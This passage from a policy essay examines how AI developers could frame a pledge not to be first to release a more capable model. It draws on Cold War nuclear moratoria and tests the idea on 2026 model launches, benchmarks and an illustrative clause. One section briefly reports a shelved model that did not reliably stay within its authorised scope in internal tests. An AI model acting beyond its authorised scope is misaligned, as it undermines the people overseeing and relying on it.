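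The disputes over who was first in space only partly carry over to AI. "More capable" is as open to argument as "weapon", because one model may be better at programming and another at biology, and each company can choose the test on which its rival leads. But outsiders can test a released model, which they can't do with a Russian satellite, and developers could settle most of the argument in advance by agreeing on the tests. Unreleased models are harder for outsiders to examine, so a pledge that took account of them would again depend on guesswork.

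Some of the published advice supports being this specific. According to Hatz, Scharre and Lamberth favour limits on particular, well-defined military AI capabilities that governments can verify. Hickey draws a similar lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, arguing that permitted and restricted AI systems need to be easier to tell apart.

### Who would hold a developer to its word

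Israel has kept the same vague sentence for about sixty years, while the much more precise missile treaty collapsed over an alleged violation. Vague promises may last longer because nobody has to call them broken, but Israel's also lasted because successive American governments preferred not to challenge it.

AI developers cannot count on such a tolerant audience. When Anthropic released Claude 3, critics accused it of breaking a promise, though no written promise existed. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of three American attempts at nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, recommends defining key terms to limit misunderstandings. A vague promise may also last because it restrains very little.

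The United States could withhold fighter aircraft from Israel, but no single party has the same leverage over AI developers. The nearest equivalent might be control over advanced chips. Several works in Hatz's review propose governing AI through the chip supply, since chips are physical objects and few companies make them. A government that controlled access to chips could demand that a developer explain its promise, as Warnke demanded of Rabin.

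AI developers' promises may need someone who can make the developers explain their wording more than someone who can punish them for breaking their word. Israel's wish to buy Phantom jets obliged Rabin to explain what "introduce" meant in its nuclear promise, even though Nixon later declined to use the jets as leverage. Nobody has comparable power to make an AI company explain what its promise means.

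A company can also rewrite its policy on its own, though so can a government that has made a political pledge. Israel kept its wording and changed its explanation, while Anthropic has repeatedly changed the text. Changing the text is better for outsiders because they can compare the versions, but a rival can hardly plan around a promise that may change again within weeks.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

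A Soviet promise from the Cold War is a useful check on these inferences because it broke down in public. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. McDonnell notes that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series, enlarging it in case a pause followed. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and Eisenhower tolerated two more in the first days of November, after the pause was due to begin.

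AI developers could time a pledge in the same way. A company would give up the least by making its promise just after releasing its best model. If it announced a starting date, it would have a reason to rush out other models before then.

The Soviet Union renewed its promise on 28 August 1959, saying it would resume nuclear testing only if the Western powers did (The Press, *Atom Tests*, 1959). That month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also said he was ready to accept a solemn obligation "not to be the first" to test again. The Australian prime minister, Menzies (1961), quoted this offer in *Statement by the Prime Minister* after the moratorium had collapsed.

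The renewed promise did not say which countries were "the Western Powers". The same Soviet statement offered a treaty to the American and British governments by name, and McDonnell describes the promise as depending on those two. But France was preparing its first nuclear test, in the Sahara. The Press' *French Bomb* (1959) reported that French officials said the next day that the Soviet decision did not oblige France to cancel the test. France exploded the bomb on 13 February 1960. France was plainly a Western power, but it could not strictly "resume" testing because it had never tested before.

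The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what counted as a "test". Eisenhower had approved experiments for January 1960 with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, which McDonnell says violated at least the spirit of the moratorium. That July, according to the New Zealand Press Association, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin threatened to resume Soviet testing if the Americans went ahead with a series of underground research explosions. He said their real purpose was to develop weapons.

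| Event | What it meant for the Soviet promise |
|---|---|
| American experiments below a pound of TNT, planned for January 1960 | The promise lapsed, if explosions that small were weapons tests |
| France's first test, 13 February 1960 | The promise lapsed, if France was a counted party and a first test could count as resuming |
| Soviet test, 1 September 1961 | The Soviet Union broke the promise, if no earlier event had made it lapse |

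The Soviet Union did not treat the first French test, or the two that followed in 1960, as the end of its promise. By Menzies' account, it first raised the French tests at the Geneva negotiations in March 1961, more than a year after the first test. France tested a fourth bomb in April. On 15 May Tsarapkin threatened to resume Soviet tests if France or any other Western power tested again, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks*. Menzies' chronology lists no further French test, but on 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing anyway.

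American support for the moratorium was weakening as well. Data from the American tests of late 1958 suggested that detectors could miss underground explosions of up to about 20 kilotons, four times the earlier estimate. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union had tested in secret, yet the fear that it might strengthened the case for American tests. Fear that a rival might be hiding an AI model could likewise strengthen a developer's case for ending its own restraint, even if it thought its rivals were probably keeping their word.

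Moscow blamed its resumption of nuclear tests on the "threatening attitude" of the United States and its allies over Berlin, according to a press digest, Realtime1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*. The CIA (1961) thought Berlin had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) also found growing technical reasons to test, of which missile defence was probably the most urgent.

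The Soviet side also used the French tests in its arguments. Czechoslovakia defended the Soviet decision partly by citing them in a declaration it sent to the United Nations with a *Note Verbale Dated 5 September 1961 from the Permanent Mission of Czechoslovakia*. In October, according to NZPA-Reuter's *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*, Moscow Radio claimed that France had shared its results with the United States. American and British delegates had denied this in May.

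France's tests probably did not cause the Soviet Union to resume testing, but they gave Moscow and its allies an excuse. Moscow could ignore the French tests while the moratorium suited it, then argue that the West had never really stopped when it wanted to test again. Menzies pointed out that the Soviet Union exploded four bombs in six days, which must have taken long preparation. A promise not to test did not forbid that preparation, just as a promise not to release a model does not forbid training it.

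AI has far more possible third parties, because any developer might release a strong model. If a pledge counts all of them, the least careful developer can end it for everyone by releasing first. Counting only two or three may leave a company bound by its promise while an uncounted rival takes its customers. Either choice would be better than leaving the question open, because the pledger could then decide later whose release counted.

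Moscow's complaint about shared test results points to another loophole. A developer could help a partner build a model, let the partner release it first, and then say that its own pledge had lapsed. A careful pledge would treat a developer and its close partners as one party. The Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) understood that an ally could spoil an agreement, and warned China in a letter that a Chinese test would probably give Western countries grounds to abandon a test ban.

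The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 held up better than the moratorium when other countries tested. France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, but the National Security Archive credits the treaty with ending such tests by the superpowers. The ban applied regardless of who tested first, so a French test did not by itself release any party from it. The treaty also restricted the superpowers less than the moratorium had, because they could still test underground.

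The collapse of the moratorium also made later promises harder to accept. After 1961 the United States opposed any suspension of underground testing without a formal agreement, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968). If an AI developer used a minor rival's release as an excuse to drop its pledge, other companies might no longer trust its word enough to hold back themselves.

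## Writing a release-based pledge and testing it on the models of 2026

Suppose a company's release-based pledge reads, "We will not be first to release a model above the best released one." The word "first" is redundant, because any model better than the best released one is the first at its level. The pledge limits the company to releasing models no better than the best one already released.

Two launches in September 2026 are a good test of the sentence because they came two days apart. By 7 August OpenAI had acknowledged having an unreleased model called Astra. It slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities might cross OpenAI's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered to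 all its customers the same day. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations" and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser ones, for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners could use Mythos.

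### Choosing the act

Suppose for now that both companies' new models were better than anything released by August. The table shows which company went first under each reading of "release".

| Reading of "release" | OpenAI's Astra | Anthropic's 5.1 models | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has trained the model | By 7 August | Not known | Not known |
| The company uses it internally | By 7 August | Not known | Not known |
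| The company tells the public about it | By 7 August | 1 September | OpenAI |
| Outside testers can use it | Before 3 September | Not known | Not known |
| Chosen customers can use it | 3 September | 1 September | Anthropic |
| Any paying customer can use it | Some days after 3 September | 1 September (Fable) | Anthropic |
| Any paying customer can use all its hacking abilities | Not released | Not released | Nobody |

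A pledge not to train a better model would apply earliest, before anyone could steal the model or put it to work. But a company doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so it could break the promise by accident. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the company had kept its promise. They should be suspicious if a company keeps describing a model as unfinished while its staff rely on it.

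A pledge covering internal use is better if the main worry is that AI will speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to accelerate AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's researchers could presumably use that ability before any customer could. But such a pledge is hard for outsiders to check, because they depend on the company to report when internal use began. If the reported gap between first internal use and first sale grows, a pledge that covers only release will leave a longer period of internal use uncovered.

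Announcements are easy to date, but they are a poor trigger for a pledge. OpenAI disclosed Astra in August with a warning about its possible dangers, and a pledge against announcing first would have penalised the company for giving that warning. A rival could also free everyone from their pledges by announcing a model it had not finished. Announcements with no product behind them would suggest this was happening.

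Limited access covers restricted models such as Mythos 5.1, which at its launch was open only to a set of American organisations, according to tbreak (2026). It is hard to decide how few users still count as a release. OpenAI's launch page quotes Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, on its "early testing" of Astra, so some outsiders evidently had the model before 3 September. If giving a model to any tester counts as a release, a company cannot have outsiders check its model without breaking its promise. Exempting testers solves this, but a company could abuse the exemption to sell the model. A long list of "testers" who use the model for ordinary business would show that this had happened.

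General availability is the easiest kind of release to check, since anyone willing to pay can try the model. But a pledge that covers only general availability would let a company sell its best model to chosen customers for years. The warning sign would be a restricted model that keeps improving while the public one stays just under the pledge's limit.

The last row of the table is the strictest reading. At launch, Astra refused advanced hacking requests, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, and Fable 5.1 had safeguards that Mythos did not. A company could argue that it had never released its model because the public could not use all of its capabilities. A drafter should rule that argument out, since a clever user may find a way around a safeguard.

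### Choosing the measure of capability

The table above is based on the assumption that both models were better than their predecessors, but which of the two was better depends on the test. These scores come from OpenAI's launch page except where noted.

| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's figures) | 165 | 167 | Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 87.8% | 97.6% | Astra |
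| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions, with tools | 65.0% | 57.2% | Fable 5.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 65.7 | 61.2 | Fable 5.1 |
| The same index on 9 September (Artificial Analysis) | Tied | Tied | Neither |

If OpenAI had made the pledge, releasing Astra on 3 September would have complied with it when judged by the academic questions, but not by the mathematics problems. If the pledge named no test, OpenAI could have picked the one that suited it. It could have done so without hiding anything, because its own launch table shows its rival ahead on two of the measures.

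A single test is easy to understand, but companies can train for it, and it can't measure further progress once a model reaches the top score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. No later model can score higher, so a pledge tied to that test would no longer restrain anyone. A best score near the maximum is a sign that the drafter needs a new test.

An index that combines many tests is harder to game and lasts longer, but its publisher can revise it. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 led Astra by 4.5 points on one version of the Artificial Analysis index, but the two were tied on the version in use by 9 September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows that by November the same Astra's score was 57 instead of 61.2. A pledge therefore has to name a version or require the judge to rescore every model whenever the version changes.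 Companies quoting different versions of the same index would be a bad sign.

The way the judge runs a test matters too. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments through a harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that had features designed by OpenAI, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also gave it 62.7% on its standard harness. Astra led either way, since the best Claude score in OpenAI's table was 30.2%. But a later rival that scored 80% on the standard harness would beat Astra's 62.7% and fall short of its 99.9%.

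OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November raised a similar problem. The company claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks that triggered a fallback model. The two models also ran at different effort settings. The claimed lead could still be correct, but a judge would have to decide in advance how to treat such tasks. Otherwise a company's strict safeguards might make its model appear less capable than it is, which would lower the limit for its rivals.

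A drafter who mainly fears misuse could measure dangerous abilities directly, for instance with tests of hacking or biology. These tests are more closely related to the harm than a general index is. But developers often run them privately and, for good reason, keep some of the questions secret, so rivals would have to trust the results.

### Working out the margin

The Epoch Capabilities Index can help set the margin within which two models count as equal, because its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an error range for most scores. The index combines many tests into one scale, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

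A gap of *m* points on an index that rises by *r* points a year is worth *m*/*r* years of progress. Astra's lead of 2 points over Fable 5.1 is therefore worth

2/14 × 52 ≈ 7.4 weeks,

or just under 7 weeks at 15 points a year, the rate in some earlier estimates. OpenAI's model was about seven weeks ahead on this measure, although it came out only two days later.

The scores are not precise enough to make seven weeks a clear lead. Epoch AI's trend table gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.06, while another of its tables gives it 153.99. The model had not changed, so re-estimation alone can move a score by almost a point, or half of Astra's lead.

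The statistical error is larger. For Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, Epoch estimates a score of 162.5 and gives a 90 percent range from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3.2 points either way. If two models each have an error of that size and the errors are independent, the error on the gap between them is

√(3.2² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.5 points.

On these assumptions, a 2-point lead implies a roughly 77 percent chance that Astra really was the more capable model. The errors in the two models' scores are probably correlated, because the scores come from many of the same tests, which would make the true figure somewhat higher. Even so, such evidence would be weak grounds for accusing a company of breaking a promise.

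The next table shows results for several margins. Fable 5 was the best released model on the index before September. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher, and Astra scored 2 points higher than Fable 5.1.

| Margin | Reason for choosing it | Worth in progress | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Strictest reading | None | Over | Over |
| 1 point | Covers re-estimation | 4 weeks | Over | Over |
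| 3 points | A compromise | 11 weeks | Within | Within |
| 4.5 points | Covers statistical error | 17 weeks | Within | Within |

Both companies would have broken the pledge with no margin but kept it with a margin of 3 points, even though the best released score rose by 4.5 points in three days, about as much as it ordinarily rises in nearly four months. A margin wide enough to prevent false accusations also lets companies take turns raising the limit, so the drafter has to decide which problem is worse. If each new release lands just inside the margin, the companies are using it as permission to advance.

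The order of the launches also mattered. If Anthropic had waited until October, OpenAI would have been measured against Fable 5, and Astra would have been 4.5 points above the best released model instead of 2. A company under such a pledge would have good reason to find out when its rivals planned to launch and to release its own model just after them.

### Choosing whose models count

The phrase "the best released one" leaves unclear whether the company's own models count. If we accept Epoch's figure of 165, Fable 5.1 was 2.5 points above Anthropic's Fable 5 and 3.3 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model from any other company. With a margin of 3 points, Anthropic would have kept the pledge if its own models counted and broken it if they did not. Excluding them is stricter and stops a leading company from using each of its models to justify the next, but such a company might refuse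 to sign a pledge that strict.

The simplest rule is to count every other developer, though few of them could raise the limit at present. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. Leaving out the developers of open-weight models would rarely have changed the limit, but it would matter much more if that gap closed.

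A list of named rivals gives the company more certainty, but the list can go out of date and an omission can change the result. In November, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) recounts, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives their scores on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index:

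| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 62 |

OpenAI would have been 3 points under the limit with Anthropic on its list, but 2 points over with only Google on it. The pledge would really have tested Anthropic that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the same version, so Fable 5.2 was probably well above anything its rivals had released.

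A drafter also has to decide whether a withdrawn model still counts. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, disabled it worldwide later that month after an order from the US government, and restored access on 1 July. If only models on sale count, the limit on Epoch's index would have fallen by 0.8 points while Fable 5 was unavailable, then risen again. The drop would be larger if the withdrawn model were far ahead of the rest. Counting withdrawn models would keep the limit steady, but it would let rivals match a model that its developer had withdrawn because it was dangerous. It seems better to stop counting a model that its developer or a government has withdrawn for safety reasons, without requiring other developers to withdraw models they have already released.

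### Choosing the judge

A company can judge fastest whether its own model complies with the pledge, and only the company is sure to have access to its unreleased models. But rivals cannot easily check its figures. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference note about the organisation, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch could therefore find that a new model exceeded the limit even if Anthropic had concluded in good faith, weeks earlier, that it was within it.

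An outside evaluator is more credible, but it needs to get the model in time. Artificial Analysis's comparison declaring a tie is dated six days after Astra's rollout began, which would be too late to prevent a breach. Earlier testing is possible. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes an official of the ARC Prize Foundation on its results, and according to the same reference note, Epoch tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release. The evaluator would still depend on the company for access. The arrangement is failing if a company changes evaluators after a bad result, or hires several and publishes only the best score.

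Companies that made the same pledge could judge one another's compliance through a joint committee. They have the expertise and a strong motive to catch cheating, but an equally strong motive to delay a competitor's product. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on when to launch. The committee would be of little use if its members always voted along company lines.

Governments have more power than any of these. The American government had already forced one frontier model offline in June, and tbreak reports that Anthropic was coordinating with the government on who could use Mythos 5.1. A government body acting as judge could demand to see unreleased models, but other countries would have reason to doubt its fairness, especially if it never ruled against a company from its own country.

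### Deciding what follows a lapse

One simple reading, and the closest to the arms-control pledges, is that a rival's release frees the company completely. OpenAI could then have answered Fable 5.1 with a model of any strength, even one 20 points higher. For AI, it makes more sense to let the company go only as far as the new limit, which keeps some restraint in place after every release.

A waiting period would add to that. If a rival's model counted only after 14 days on general sale, Fable 5.1 would have raised OpenAI's limit on 15 September instead of 1 September. The wait would give a judge time to test the rival's model and correct a mistake. It would also make companies less inclined to keep a model ready and launch it as soon as a rival releases one. But the company that waits would lose two weeks of sales, which matter a good deal in a month such as November 2026.

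Companies that pledge not to be first and then repeatedly launch within days of a rival may be treating the pledge as permission to launch as soon as a rival does. OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, but this does not prove that OpenAI was waiting for Anthropic. OpenAI had made no such pledge and said its delay was for safety testing. But anyone judging a company that had made the pledge should ask what it would have done if its rival had launched a month later.

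A lapse should also affect only the capability limit. If a company is allowed to drop a safeguard because a rival has released a stronger model, it has merged two promises with different purposes.

### Deciding how the company may change the pledge

A pledge means very little if the company can rewrite it on the day of a launch. A notice period for changes helps only if it is longer than the usual time between leading models. In 2026, new models took the top place on Epoch's index every four to seven weeks, on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April and 9 June. Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later. With a 30-day notice period, a company could wait until it had a model that would take the top place, give notice, and launch it roughly on schedule.

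A ninety-day notice period would have been longer than any of those gaps. To release Astra on 3 September free of the pledge, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 5 June, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5. OpenAI could hardly have known by then how Astra would compare with its rivals in September.

The alternative is a fixed term, such as a year, with no right to leave early. Rivals could then plan around the pledge more easily. But a company might develop its best model in private and release it the day after the term ended, and it might be unwilling to sign without a way out. Under either arrangement, changing the pledge shortly before a major launch suggests that the company is fitting its promise to its product, particularly if it changes a definition but not the main sentence.

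### Testing the pledge on models that nobody released

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept the model for further training.

A pledge about release would never have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. Without an outside score, nobody could have said whether the model was above the limit. OpenAI might have broken a pledge about internal use by continuing to work with the model. From outside, shelving it would have looked the same as keeping a pledge. The reported reason had nothing to do with rivals, so a company could get credit for restraint it would have shown anyway.

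OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news of the shelving. It is plausible, but not established, that the new model was built on the shelved one. If it was, the public saw only the end of the process, while OpenAI had access to the model's abilities throughout.

In the second case, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October, some with proofs that a computer can check. The public could read the manuscripts but could not use the model that produced them, so OpenAI had not released the model in the ordinary sense of the word.

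The manuscripts are some evidence of what the model could do, but they are a poor substitute for a score, because OpenAI chose what to publish and a collection of successes doesn't show how often the model failed. OpenAI also warned that the results without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors. A judge could reasonably suspect that the model was better at mathematics than any model on sale, but could not place it on Epoch's index.

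Publishing papers is fairly harmless, but a company could get around a release-based pledge in the same way, by running its best model itself and selling drug designs, software or legal advice without giving customers access to the model. To prevent this, a drafter could treat a model as released once the company runs it on problems that outsiders have set. OpenAI's mathematics papers would probably still fall outside that rule, because open problems in mathematics don't belong to anyone in particular.

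### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration. It uses a 3-point margin on Epoch's index, and another drafter could defend a different number.

> 1. *Act.* The company will not let outsiders use a model that scores above the limit, or run such a model on problems outsiders have set. Unpaid safety testers are exempt if the company publishes how many there are.
> 2. *Limit.* The limit is 3 points above the best score of any model that a counted party has had on general sale, or free to download, for at least 14 days.
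> 3. *Counted parties.* Every other developer counts, unless it shares owners, model files or unreleased models with the company. A model stops counting if its developer or a government withdraws it for safety reasons.
> 4. *Judge.* An outside evaluator, named in advance, scores the model before release. It uses the same index version, harness and effort setting for every model, and the loosest safeguards any customer will have.
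> 5. *Internal use.* If the company begins to use a model above the limit for its own work, it will announce this within 14 days.
> 6. *Lapse.* When a counted party raises the limit, the company may release models up to the new limit. Its other safety commitments stay in force.
> 7. *Change.* The company may change or end this pledge after 90 days' public notice, with reasons.

If OpenAI alone had adopted this clause, it would have had to hold Astra back on 3 September. Fable 5.1 would not yet have counted, so the limit would have been 3 points above Fable 5's score, or 165.5, and Astra scored 167. Twelve days later, on 15 September, the limit would have risen to 168 and OpenAI could have released Astra.

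The result could have been different if Anthropic had adopted the clause too. Its limit on 1 September would have been 164.7, measured from GPT-5.5 Pro, and Fable 5.1 scored 165. Rounding could remove that excess, but if the evaluator had upheld it, neither company could have launched, because each would have been waiting for a model that the other was not allowed to release.

Either company could have ended the wait by releasing a weaker model. An OpenAI model that scored 165 would have been within OpenAI's limit, and 14 days later it would have raised Anthropic's limit to 168. Two companies could keep raising each other's limits this way indefinitely unless the clause also capped how far the limit may rise in a year.

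The clause also relies on an average, which can hide a model's exceptional ability at something dangerous. Astra scored only 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, but by OpenAI's figures it succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking test, compared with 30.4% for Fable 5.1. A separate limit for such abilities would help, but the evaluator would have to test for them before each release and might be unable to publish the details.

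Internal use remains the largest gap. The clause requires the company to admit that it is using a stronger model but does not restrict how the company uses that model, and the company decides when to bring in the evaluator.
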